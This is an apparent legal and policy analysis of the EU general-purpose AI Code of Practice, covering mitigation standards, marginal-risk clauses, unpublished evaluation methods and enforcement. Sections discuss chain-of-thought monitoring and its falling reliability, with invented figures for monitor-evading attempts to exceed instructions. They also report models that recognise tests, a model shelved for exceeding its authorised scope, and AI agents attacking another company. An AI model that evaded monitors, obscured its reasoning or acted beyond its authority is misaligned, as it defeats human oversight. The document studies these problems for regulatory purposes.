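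The same report compares the Code with best practices in other safety-critical industries. Those practices apply well to organisational questions, because banks and airlines also have to separate the people who take risks from those who check them. They offer less guidance on alignment, because no older industry has had to align a machine that might recognise when it is being inspected. Safety cases, safety margins and multiple layers of protection still apply, because they were designed for systems whose parts sometimes fail.

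### Why Measure 5.1 says "appropriate"

The Code sets a higher standard for evaluations than for safety mitigations, even though the mitigations are what protect people. The chapter does not explain why, but its structure suggests several reasons.

One explanation is that the drafters were following the same split in Article 55. Another is that a safeguard has to fit how the company distributes the model. A filter on requests can work well when customers can only reach the model through the company's servers, but if anyone can download the model, users can remove the filter, however advanced it is. Measure 5.1 accordingly requires signatories to consider their release strategy and to make the safeguards robust enough against people who try to break them.

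The main reason Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" rather than "state-of-the-art" mitigations is probably that an old, simple safeguard may be enough for a weak model, while the best one available may be too little for a very capable model. If the measure had required state-of-the-art mitigations, a company could have argued that using them was enough to comply, whatever risk remained. "Appropriate" ties the safeguard to its purpose, which under Commitment 5 is an acceptable level of risk.

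The examples in Measure 5.1 are also at very different stages of development. Companies routinely limit early access to selected users and train models to refuse certain requests. The list includes techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, but for large language models these techniques are still a research aim. No company could therefore do everything on the list, though almost any company already does something on it.

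The looser word gives companies room to choose cheap safeguards. Recital (a) narrows that room somewhat, but Appendix 3.3 probably has more effect. It requires companies to test whether their safeguards work, using at least state-of-the-art techniques, and to test more broadly and deeply the more the decision to release depends on a safeguard. A company may therefore use an immature method, but it shouldn't rely on the method more than the test results support.

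For example, an Anthropic paper of August 2026 covers automated researchers, which are AI systems that do research, in this case to mitigate alignment failures in models. One company's recent technique is neither generally acknowledged nor best practice, but it could still be an appropriate mitigation.

Anyone who used the method would have to prove that it works on the model in question. That would be harder than usual because an AI system would have done the work, and its report of success is weak evidence if the system might share the fault it was supposed to remove. People, or tests that do not depend on the same system, would have to check the result.

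### Test case: monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many advanced models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a person or another AI model read these steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test or go beyond the user's instructions. This is one of the few ways to notice a bad intention before the model acts on it, but it works only if the steps are understandable and reflect how the model actually arrives at its actions.

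The Code mentions this kind of monitoring in several places and treats it differently in each. Measure 3.5 lists monitoring hidden chains of thought as an example of how to watch a model after release. Measure 5.1 includes techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among the emerging mitigations. So the drafters saw reading the reasoning as an available way to gather information in 2025, but saw relying on it as a safeguard as newer.

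| Yardstick | Does reasoning monitoring meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice (Code) | Uncertain | Some leading companies use it, but there is little public evidence that providers as a group accept it as the best method |
| State of the art (Code) | Probably | Few other methods can reveal a model's plan before it acts, and research on it is very active |
| State of the art (standardisation request) | Probably not yet | Researchers have not settled how far the text can be trusted |

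On balance, monitoring a model's reasoning is at the forefront for detecting misbehaviour but still experimental as a company's only safeguard. Another reader could reasonably call it best practice already, since outside evaluators such as METR now expect to see the reasoning.

The classification matters less than whether the method works on a particular model. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported a fall in monitorability, which is roughly how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes. The method was no less advanced than before, but OpenAI could learn less from it about this model.

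Lower monitorability affects how to interpret Astra's other results, such as its clean record in OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond their authorised target. Evaluators would want to check Astra's reasoning for signs that it had recognised the test, and that check becomes less reliable.

An example with invented figures shows why the fall is dangerous. An older model tries to get around its instructions 100 times in a million tasks, and the monitor catches 90 attempts and misses 10. The next model tries only 40 times, but its reasoning is harder to follow, so the monitor catches only 28 attempts (70%) and misses 12. In the company's records, detected attempts fall from 90 to 28, which looks like a great improvement in alignment, but undetected attempts have risen by a fifth.

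The company could add a second monitor that checks only the model's actions, such as the commands it runs, and not its reasoning. Suppose this monitor catches 60% of all attempts. If the two monitors fail independently, about 5 of the 40 attempts get past both. If the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, 12 do. The second monitor therefore helps only to the extent that it catches attempts the first one misses, and the company has to test for this.

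Under the consensus reading, the company could drop the monitoring entirely, because the field has not accepted it as a safeguard. That result is odd, since the Code lists the method by name.

Under the reasons reading, the company would have to report the change and explain its response. Measure 7.5 gives a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans" as an example of what the AI Office should learn from a Model Report. The company could then release the model if it explained why it still considered the monitoring useful.

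On the outcome reading, the provider would also have to decide whether 12 undetected attempts in a million tasks, or 5 with the second monitor, is acceptable. It would need to add a margin, because it can only estimate how many attempts it missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider would have to improve the monitoring, limit what the model can do, or keep the model off the market. The acceptable number would depend on what the model is used for. Twelve undetected attempts might be acceptable for an assistant that drafts letters but not for an agent that can change a power company's code.

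The provider also influences how legible its model's reasoning is, for example by filtering out training data that could lead to unfaithful reasoning (Measure 5.1). The Code does not require a provider to keep the reasoning readable in all circumstances, and giving this up might make the model much more capable. But the provider would then have chosen to lose a safeguard, and would have to replace it with something equally good or accept tighter limits on the model.

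### A model that stayed on the shelf

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By November, OpenAI had published safety documentation for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

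OpenAI's decision looks like the outcome reading in practice. The fault was in the model's alignment, and no standard specified how often a model may exceed its authority. The company held the model back instead of explaining in a report that nobody knows how to solve the problem completely. The decision at least answers the objection that such a rule would be too burdensome for any company to follow. A delay of a few weeks or months hurts a company, but it did not stop OpenAI from developing its next model.

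The case is weaker evidence of a legal duty. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, and US politicians were investigating. Another incident could have harmed the company more than a delay would. There is no public evidence that Measure 4.2 influenced the decision, so the case does not show that a company under less scrutiny would do the same.

Measure 4.2 may also require more than shelving a release. It covers a model's development and use as well as its release, and the Code's glossary includes the signatory's own use. A model that exceeds its authority is also dangerous inside the company, particularly if employees use it to write code or do research. If the risks of GPT-6.1 Astra were unacceptable for development, use and release alike, OpenAI also had to stop working with the model until it had fixed the problem. If they were unacceptable only for the public,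 OpenAI could continue its internal work under stricter controls. The company would have to explain which was the case.

### When competitors are less careful

A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so several developers have reserved the right to proceed in that situation. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

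Lawyers and safety researchers call rules of this kind *marginal-risk clauses*. Under these clauses, a company should consider only the risk that its own model adds to what already exists. If a careless rival already sells a model that helps criminals write attack software, a second model with the same ability may add little harm. If the more careful company paused, the world might even become less safe, because the careless rival would then lead the development of the most advanced models.

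This argument has some basis in the Code. Signatories may study the capabilities of competing models when gathering information about a risk. A model is exempt from the cybersecurity commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

However, that exemption, which is based on what other companies have released, is explicit. Measure 4.2, which covers the decision to proceed, has no equivalent, although the drafters could have written one.

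Appendix 2 also counts against a broad exception. A company that skips some of the assessment by comparing its model with a reference model must have good insight into the reference model's design, tendencies and safeguards, which it seldom has for a rival's closed model. The comparison also fails if there are reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A careless competitor's model is therefore a poor choice of reference model.

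The AI Office took a position on the clauses on 17 July 2026, at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with the companies that signed it. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, it said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The German trade outlet Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office's account of the meeting, published on 3 August, sets strict conditions for evidence and procedure, and that pointing to the competition is not enough. The outlet infers that a company would have to document which rival model it uses for comparison, and notes that the AI Office has not yet settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

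This is a compromise. The AI Office could have rejected the clauses under the wording of Measure 4.2, but it did not. Its position matters to signatories because recital (i) requires the chapter to be interpreted in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. However, a statement at a meeting is fairly informal guidance and would not bind a court.

The position is compatible with Measure 4.2 only if the clause is part of the test of acceptable risk. A company could write into its Framework, in advance, that it will consider how much risk its model adds to that from models already on the market, and justify under Measure 4.1 why this keeps the risk acceptable. It would then proceed because it had found the risk acceptable. But a clause directly contradicts the measure if it lets a company proceed with a risk it admits is unacceptable on the grounds that a rival is doing the same. Anthropic's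 clause seems closer to this second kind, because its trigger is the company's position in the race, which is not evidence of how likely its own model is to cause harm.

Marginal-risk reasoning also works best for misuse, where one model can substitute for another. A criminal who already has a capable assistant gains little from a second. The same reasoning does not apply to loss of control, because each misaligned model is a separate danger. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%. A company that used a rival's carelessness to justify releasing its own poorly aligned model would therefore nearly double the risk. For alignment, the exceptional circumstances that the AI Office has in mind should be very rare.

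## Can unpublished methods count as the state of the art?

Marginal-risk clauses let a company use a rival's model to justify its own, but doing so requires knowing a good deal about that rival. The Code's standards for methods raise the same problem. Best practice depends on what providers accept, and the state of the art depends on where the forefront is, but a handful of competing companies do much of the relevant work and publish only part of it.

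Suppose laboratory A discovers a better way to bring out a model's hacking skills. Its new model solves 26 of 40 hacking puzzles in the best published test and 34 when A uses the new method. A uses the method internally and tells no other company about it. Laboratory B then releases a similar model after running only the published test.

### Whose acceptance counts

Under the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter, best practice depends on the views of all providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they have signed the Code. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model with systemic risk, so their views don't count. Meta refused to sign, but its views count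 if one of its models poses systemic risk. The AI Office might therefore need to know which tests Meta accepts, although Meta hasn't committed to telling it.

The group could also grow beyond the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters assumed. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to deal with this. If the Commission doesn't, companies well behind the frontier could join the group, and many more providers would have to accept a demanding method before it became best practice. The glossary doesn't specify how many providers have to accept a method, so even in a group of five, it's unclear whether one company's disagreement would keep a method from becoming best practice.

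A's method is clearly not best practice, since companies that have never heard of it cannot have accepted it. The case would be harder if three of the five companies had independently discovered the same method and kept it secret. Each would regard it as the best available, which might satisfy a literal reading of the definition. But the glossary requires acceptance "amongst" providers, which suggests a shared view, and the other two companies could not have known about the method. It is therefore probably not best practice yet.

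### What a secret method does for its owner

The glossary's definition of the state of the art does not mention acceptance or publication. It covers the forefront of "technology" as well as research, and companies often keep technology secret. Under the Code, companies may also disclose a test to the AI Office instead of publishing it. A company can therefore rely on its secret method to meet its own duty, provided it can show that the method works.

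A probably also has to use it. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model, and A knows that the published test underestimates its model. A would therefore not comply if it based its safety decision on 26 solved puzzles, whereas B can comply using the same figure because it has no reason to think the figure is wrong.

This creates a bad incentive, because a company that looks for better methods takes on a heavier duty than one that doesn't. Recital (f) offsets this a little by crediting providers for advancing the state of the art. Measure 3.1 helps more, because it requires signatories to gather general information about each risk, such as through literature reviews, market analyses and expert interviews. A company that never reads the research can hardly claim it didn't know about a published method.

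### What a rival can be expected to know

The closest legal model for B's position is the development-risk defence in product liability, under which, since C-300/95, knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible. Applied to A's method, this test gives different answers depending on how far the knowledge has spread:

| Where the knowledge is | Does it count against B? |
|---|---|
| A describes the method in a paper or preprint | Yes, from publication, after a reasonable time to adopt it |
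| A publishes the score of 34 but not the method | The score does, the method doesn't |
| A shares the method within an industry group | Yes if B is a member, otherwise no |
| An outside evaluator learns the method from A under a confidentiality agreement and later tests B's model | No |
| An engineer who knows the method moves from A to B | Probably not, because trade-secret law may forbid B to use it |
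| A describes the method only in its report to the AI Office | No |

The situation in the second row is likely to be common, because companies like to publish high scores. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from software that rival developers cannot use. Once B knows that a similar model solved 34 puzzles, it has good reason to doubt its own result of 26. B should therefore widen its safety margin and try harder to bring out its model's abilities, but it doesn't have to reproduce an unpublished method.

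The analogy with product liability is imperfect. The defence concerns whether anyone could have discovered a defect, and a producer can act on a warning as soon as it reads one. A testing method is harder to adopt, because a published description may leave out details, and running the method may require expensive computing and staff who know how to use it. B would need time to adopt even a published method.

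The two rules also differ in timing. The defence depends on what was accessible when the product was released, but under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a better evaluation method can require a provider to reopen the assessment of a model already on the market. If A publishes six months after B's release, B may therefore have to reassess its model.

A more serious problem is why the knowledge is inaccessible. In Advocate General Tesauro's example, distance and language, not secrecy, kept European producers from reading the work of a researcher in Manchuria, and no producer benefited from that. In AI, the people with the best knowledge often work for the regulated companies, which can choose to keep it from each other. An accessibility test protects B from an unfair accusation, but it would also lower the standard for every company if they all published less.

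### What only the AI Office sees

The AI Office knows more than any of the competitors, because signatories have to send it material that they don't publish:

| Material | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Unredacted, within five business days of the company's internal approval | Summary, if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Summary, on the same condition |
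| Detailed records of evaluations and safeguards | On request, for at least ten years after release | No duty to publish |
| Reasons for choosing a particular method | On request | No duty to publish |

The Model Report would be very valuable to a competitor. It would reveal A's method, because it must describe how the company elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a general description of the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months.

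Under Measure 10.2, the public summaries can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reader of the summaries could therefore learn that A tested for hacking skills and what it concluded, but not how it got from 26 to 34.

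The Office also has incomplete information. Signatories may redact a Model Report where national security law requires it. This could matter most for nuclear risks, where evaluators sometimes use substitutes for classified material and a company may not be allowed to explain how it chose them. The Code does not require Meta and other non-signatories to send the Office these reports, though the Office can demand information from them under the Act.

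Access to the models has also varied. In May 2026, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) va oferi UE acces la noul model GPT-5.5-Cyber*, OpenAI offered EU bodies, including the AI Office, access to its cybersecurity model. Anthropic had not yet given the EU access to evaluate its Mythos model, a month after launching it and after four or five meetings with the Commission. An official comparing the two companies' methods at that point would have known much more about OpenAI's.

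### Judging one company by another's file

Under recital (d) of the chapter, the AI Office will treat what signatories send it in accordance with Article 78 of the Act, which obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The article still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. The Code's Transparency chapter has similar limits, according to Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office Publishes The Final Version* (2025).

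The Office therefore can't show B the relevant pages of A's report, and it could not safely rely on them in secret. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (Case 85/76), a 1979 competition judgment, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use facts or documents against a company that it refuses to disclose, if the refusal harms the company's defence. So a decision that fined B for ignoring an undisclosed method would probably fail. Even if A agreed to disclosure afterwards, B could reply that it had no access to the method when it ran its tests.

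But officials can still use what they have read to guide an investigation. In *Asociación Española de Banca Privada* (C-67/91, 1992), the Court held that Spain's competition authority could not use as evidence information that banks had given the Commission for another purpose. It added that national authorities need not suffer "acute amnesia" and could treat the information as a reason to open their own investigation. The case concerned competition law, but the same compromise would suit the AI Act. The Office could use A's report to decide what to ask B, then build its case on B's answers and public research.

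Even a question can reveal a secret, though. If an official asked B whether it had tried a particular combination of retraining and extra tools, B would guess that the combination works. The Office could avoid this by describing the result instead of the method. When signatories identify risks, Measure 2.1 requires them to take into account relevant information that the Office sends them directly or publishes. The Office could tell all providers that some models solve far more hacking puzzles than the published test showed. B could then no longer treat 26 as a reliable figure, but it would not learn the method.

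Anonymity is hard to preserve in such a small group. If there are five providers, each recipient of the warning can rule itself out, leaving four candidates. It could often guess the right one from recent release dates. The Office could wait until several companies had reported similar results, but this would delay a warning that might be urgent.

### Keeping the yardstick low

Providers can keep the standard of best practice low by not accepting expensive methods, but a university or government institute can still advance the forefront by publishing a better test.

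Secrecy works better than refusal, particularly in areas that outsiders can't study. Anybody with the money can design hacking puzzles, but research on a frontier model's hidden reasoning or internal activity usually needs the developer's cooperation, and alignment depends heavily on this kind of access. If the developers stopped publishing in this area, hardly anyone else could advance the state of the art.

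If companies agreed to hold back safety methods, they would risk breaking competition law. In July 2021, the Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. For more than five years they had avoided competing to clean it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. Similar collusion between AI companies would do more damage to the law itself. The car makers still had to meet a fixed emissions limit, but if AI companies agreed to neglect a test, they could weaken the duty to use it.

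Companies that each decided independently to publish less would not be a cartel. They often have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A better way to elicit a model's abilities may also be a better way to build a commercial product, and a detailed description of a safeguard can help people who want to get around it. An outsider would struggle to tell these motives from a wish to keep the standard low.

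A company that leads in safety research also has a motive to publish the expensive tests it already uses, because publication can force its competitors to pay for them too. This works only where the company's safety methods reveal little about how it makes its models more capable.

### Where practice could become common knowledge

The Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs, helps them apply the Code consistently. If its members agreed that a certain test was the best available, this would be strong evidence of acceptance. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the July 2026 meeting they discussed how information about real-world use could supplement tests done before release. Digital Magazin argues that such meetings show how the Office interprets individual measures long before the first fines. But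 Meta does not have a signatory's seat, some members have no systemic-risk model, and the published account of the July meeting concerns how to read the Code rather than which tests to run.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Recital (e) of the Code encourages such arrangements by mentioning shared evaluation methods and agreements to exchange information. If most of the leading providers learned of A's method through the Forum and accepted it as the best, it could become best practice without ever being public. A provider outside the Forum would then not have access to the method, and the AI Office should not hold that provider to it until somebody has told the provider what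 it is.

Outside evaluators can spread knowledge more widely because some test several companies' models. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators access after release. A signatory may not retaliate against them for publishing if they follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. These terms are better than METR's when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Evaluators who can publish freely may be the best protection if companies stop publishing, though they see only what the companies give them access to.

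In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Code and with a California law on frontier AI. The framework draws on the company's older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes internal practices that go "beyond current legal requirements". That claim is harder to make under a state-of-the-art duty than under a fixed rule, because if OpenAI's internal tests are the best that anyone has, the Code may already require OpenAI to use them.

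OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026) is the company's account of how its work fits the EU rules. Infobae's *Desde las marcas de agua hasta la ciberdefensa* (2026) reports that it covers system cards (documents on a model's tests and risks), a network of outside experts who attack the models, and published specifications of how the models should behave. It gives more detail on marking generated content, where OpenAI names two techniques, C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark, and admits that metadata can get lost and that no signal works perfectly alone. Going by Infobae's summary, a competitor could copy the approach to marking but would learn mainly that OpenAI uses outside experts for evaluation.

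Similar accounts from several companies might prove that a method is accepted, though a single company's account doesn't. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already committed to or were doing voluntarily. The AI Office could use the same approach to show that a practice is common. This would mostly reveal procedures, such as publishing a framework or using outside testers, because companies describe these more readily than their technical methods.

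Two agreements outside the Code could add to the public record. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a call in Paris on 9 November 2026 for non-sensitive evaluation results to go into a public directory. The call has no timetable or penalties. In the United States, the six signatories of the Trump administration's AI accord, including Meta, have agreed to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce how they will monitor their models' alignment, so that the models don't access systems in unexpected ways. Shared controls like these would be useful evidence of what the industry considers normal. But a company should not be able to present them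 as best practice under the Code, because the glossary refers to the methods that *best* reduce risk, and the accord sets a minimum.

### Older industries as a yardstick

Nuclear operators, airlines and banks have worked under safety or risk rules for decades, and regulators have published much of what they expect. AI companies can't hide or weaken these practices by agreeing with each other. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 of the Code makes this kind of comparison with other industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and gives priorities and a detailed checklist based on its analysis.

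Under Measure 8.1, a signatory is presumed to comply if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk management and the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. As in a bank, the reason for these conditions is that people rewarded for launching a product are poor judges of its dangers.

The report applies the term "best practices" to practices from other industries, which does not match the Code's glossary. An airline's reporting system is not best practice in the Code's sense if no AI provider has adopted it. It could still be "appropriate", which includes more innovative methods. It might also qualify as the state of the art, since the glossary's definition covers the forefront of "governance", and a decades-old airline practice might be at the forefront within AI.

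No similar report on the other commitments seems to have appeared by December 2026. Commitment 9, on serious incidents, would be a natural next subject, because aviation has long experience learning from near misses, which the Code also asks signatories to track. Risk estimation under Measure 3.4 could borrow from nuclear safety, where engineers calculate how combinations of failures might lead to an accident. Older industries offer little on elicitation, because their test results don't depend on how a question is worded, so the AI Office has to work from what AI companies and their evaluators disclose.

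## How could an authority prove that a provider fell short?

An authority that brings a case has to establish what the state of the art was on a particular day and that the provider did not reach it. The AI Office can compare companies' methods only if it can see them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, request changes and impose fines. National authorities will do similar work for most high-risk systems once the duties for those systems apply in December 2027.

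### How a case starts

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, so the AI Office may first hear of a problem from the company itself. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes three other reporting channels that the office has opened. Employees and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain if they suspect that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. Members of the public have a complaints tool, but it excludes those articles, so someone who only uses a chatbot has no formal way to complain that the company behind it tested the model badly.

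Whistleblowers could be the most useful source on the state of the art. Outsiders can see that a company published the result of a weak test, but usually only an insider knows that the company also had a better test and ignored its result.

The scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a possible systemic risk. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on these alerts during the year before it gained its full powers. But *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates the members' appointments from 1 June 2026, so the panel can have helped for only the last two months of that year.

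### From a request to a fine

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the provider faces |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check compliance | A deadline for documents and other information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after a qualified alert | Tests of its model by officials or independent experts |
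| Requested measures (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | Requests to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | If the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

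*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not list Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate at the state of the art. The Commission may request mitigation only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". If a provider's tests are poor but nothing suggests that its model is dangerous, the Commission could fine the provider but has no obvious power to order better tests. It could also restrict the model's sale, since the article does not mention an evaluation as a condition for that, but a court might find the restriction disproportionate.

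The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. To evaluate a model, the Commission can ask for its weights and for the same access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the officials are testing. When it appoints outside experts, it must take into account any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it awkward to appoint METR or Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, because both have agreements with OpenAI.

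In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider can then see the file.

These rules ease the problem of secret methods. The Commission must give the accused company at least a redacted version of every document mentioned in the findings. It normally shows the complete documents only to the company's outside lawyers and technical experts, who must keep them confidential. An expert for laboratory B could therefore check the Commission's claims about laboratory A's unpublished test, provided the Commission was entitled to put A's report in the file.

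### What the Commission has to prove

Under Article 101, the Commission must itself find that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), a case about a data-protection fine, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking.

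That test leaves room for a defence when the rule is as vague as "state of the art". If experts disagreed about which of two evaluations was better, a company that chose the worse one could say it had no way of knowing. The defence would not help a company that ran only a benchmark whose faults had been public for a year.

The invented provider's model solved 12 of 40 hacking puzzles in the routine exercise set, and the provider released it without running the more demanding network test. The Commission could show what the forefront was by using the dated publications of the two other providers and the government institute that had already run the network test. The provider's own report or its answers to a request would show what it did. The Commission could then run the network test itself, and if the model solved 26 puzzles, the provider would find it hard to defend skipping the test.

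The Commission wouldn't strictly need to show that a better test would have changed the result, because the duty concerns the test, not the score. But a judge reviewing a large fine would probably want to know whether it would have.

Most evidence of fault would come from the provider's own records. Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, signatories must keep track of their key decisions. If they rely on a particular method to show that they followed the Code, they must also record why they chose it. They can assemble these records when the AI Office asks for them.

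The measure helps a company that can show it considered the network test and had a sound scientific reason to prefer another. It can harm a company whose recorded reason was that the test would have delayed the launch. A company that wrote nothing down breaks its commitment and has to reconstruct its reasons years later. Because signatories may compile the record afterwards, the AI Office would do well to ask for the original, dated documents.

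### What signing the Code changes

In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board of member states concluded that the Code is adequate, so a provider that signs it can show compliance with the Act by following it. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code, enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow it. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity. In the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

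The European Commission's list of signatories in late 2026 was as follows:

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |

Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

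A provider that breaks the Code doesn't automatically break the Act. The Commission says that the Code imposes no obligations and doesn't extend existing ones. A signatory with mediocre risk modelling, for example, would have broken its promise, but the Commission could fine it only by showing that it had also failed to assess risks as Article 55(1)(b) requires. A signatory could also argue that its tests satisfied the Act even though they fell below the "forefront" in the Code's glossary. That argument would be legally sound, though embarrassing for a company that had signed up to the glossary.

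Signing a code of practice may also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made under such codes when it sets the amount.

Under Article 55(2), a provider that neither follows the Code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". A company such as Meta, if it has a model with systemic risk, therefore has to persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough. It seems more likely, at least where fines are at stake, that a provider breaches Article 55(2) if it shows nothing, but that if it presents a serious case, the Commission must still prove that its method was inadequate. A broader reading is that a non-signatory has the whole burden of proof and loses whenever the evidence is unclear.

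### Which day counts

The Act doesn't state the date at which an authority should judge an evaluation. The Code's rules on updates give a better answer. Suppose a signatory releases one of its most capable models on 1 March 2027. The model solves 14 of 40 puzzles in the best hacking test then available, and the company's threshold for stronger safeguards is 20. On 1 June, a government institute publishes a better test, in which comparable models solve about ten more puzzles. The company runs it on 15 July, and its model solves 24.

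| Date | What the company has to do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2027 | Use at least the best test available | Measure 3.2 |
| From 1 June | Consider whether the new test undermines its earlier conclusion | Measure 7.6 |
| Within a reasonable time | Retest and update its Model Report | Measure 7.6 |
| From 15 July | Add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is unacceptable | Measure 4.2 |
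| By 1 September | Normally send an updated report anyway, six months after release | Measure 7.6 |
| By 1 March 2028 | Reassess its whole Framework and, if necessary, bring it up to the state of the art | Measure 1.3 |

The release in March remains lawful because the company used the best test that existed. The June test shows only that the company's conclusion was wrong. If the company had still not retested by Christmas, however, the AI Office would have a good case against it for its conduct since the summer.

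It is less clear when the delay would become a breach. The "reasonable" time runs from when the company becomes aware of a reason to update its report. Since the Code regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, a company might need until August to get an unfamiliar test working and run it properly, but it would struggle to explain a delay until November.

Not every new test triggers an update, because a test that finds only one more puzzle the model can solve would hardly count as a material improvement.

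For a non-signatory, the AI Office would have to derive the duty to retest from the Act itself. Under Recital 114, providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, and Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's use as well as its release. So a non-signatory probably has to retest too, but without a six-month deadline.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. If the company retested on 1 December 2027, the Commission would have until about December 2032 to fine it for the delay. By then everybody involved would know which test turned out to be right, and they would need dated evidence to show what was known in 2027.

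### The nearest court ruling

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted a state-of-the-art duty in the AI Act. The closest case is *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), from December 2023. Hackers broke into the Bulgarian tax agency's systems and published the personal data of millions of people. One victim claimed compensation, and the Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice how to judge whether the agency's security had been appropriate under Article 32 of the GDPR, which lists the state of the art among the relevant factors.

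The Court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. The national court had to examine the risks and then the nature, content and implementation of the measures, while leaving the agency some discretion. An expert report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient.

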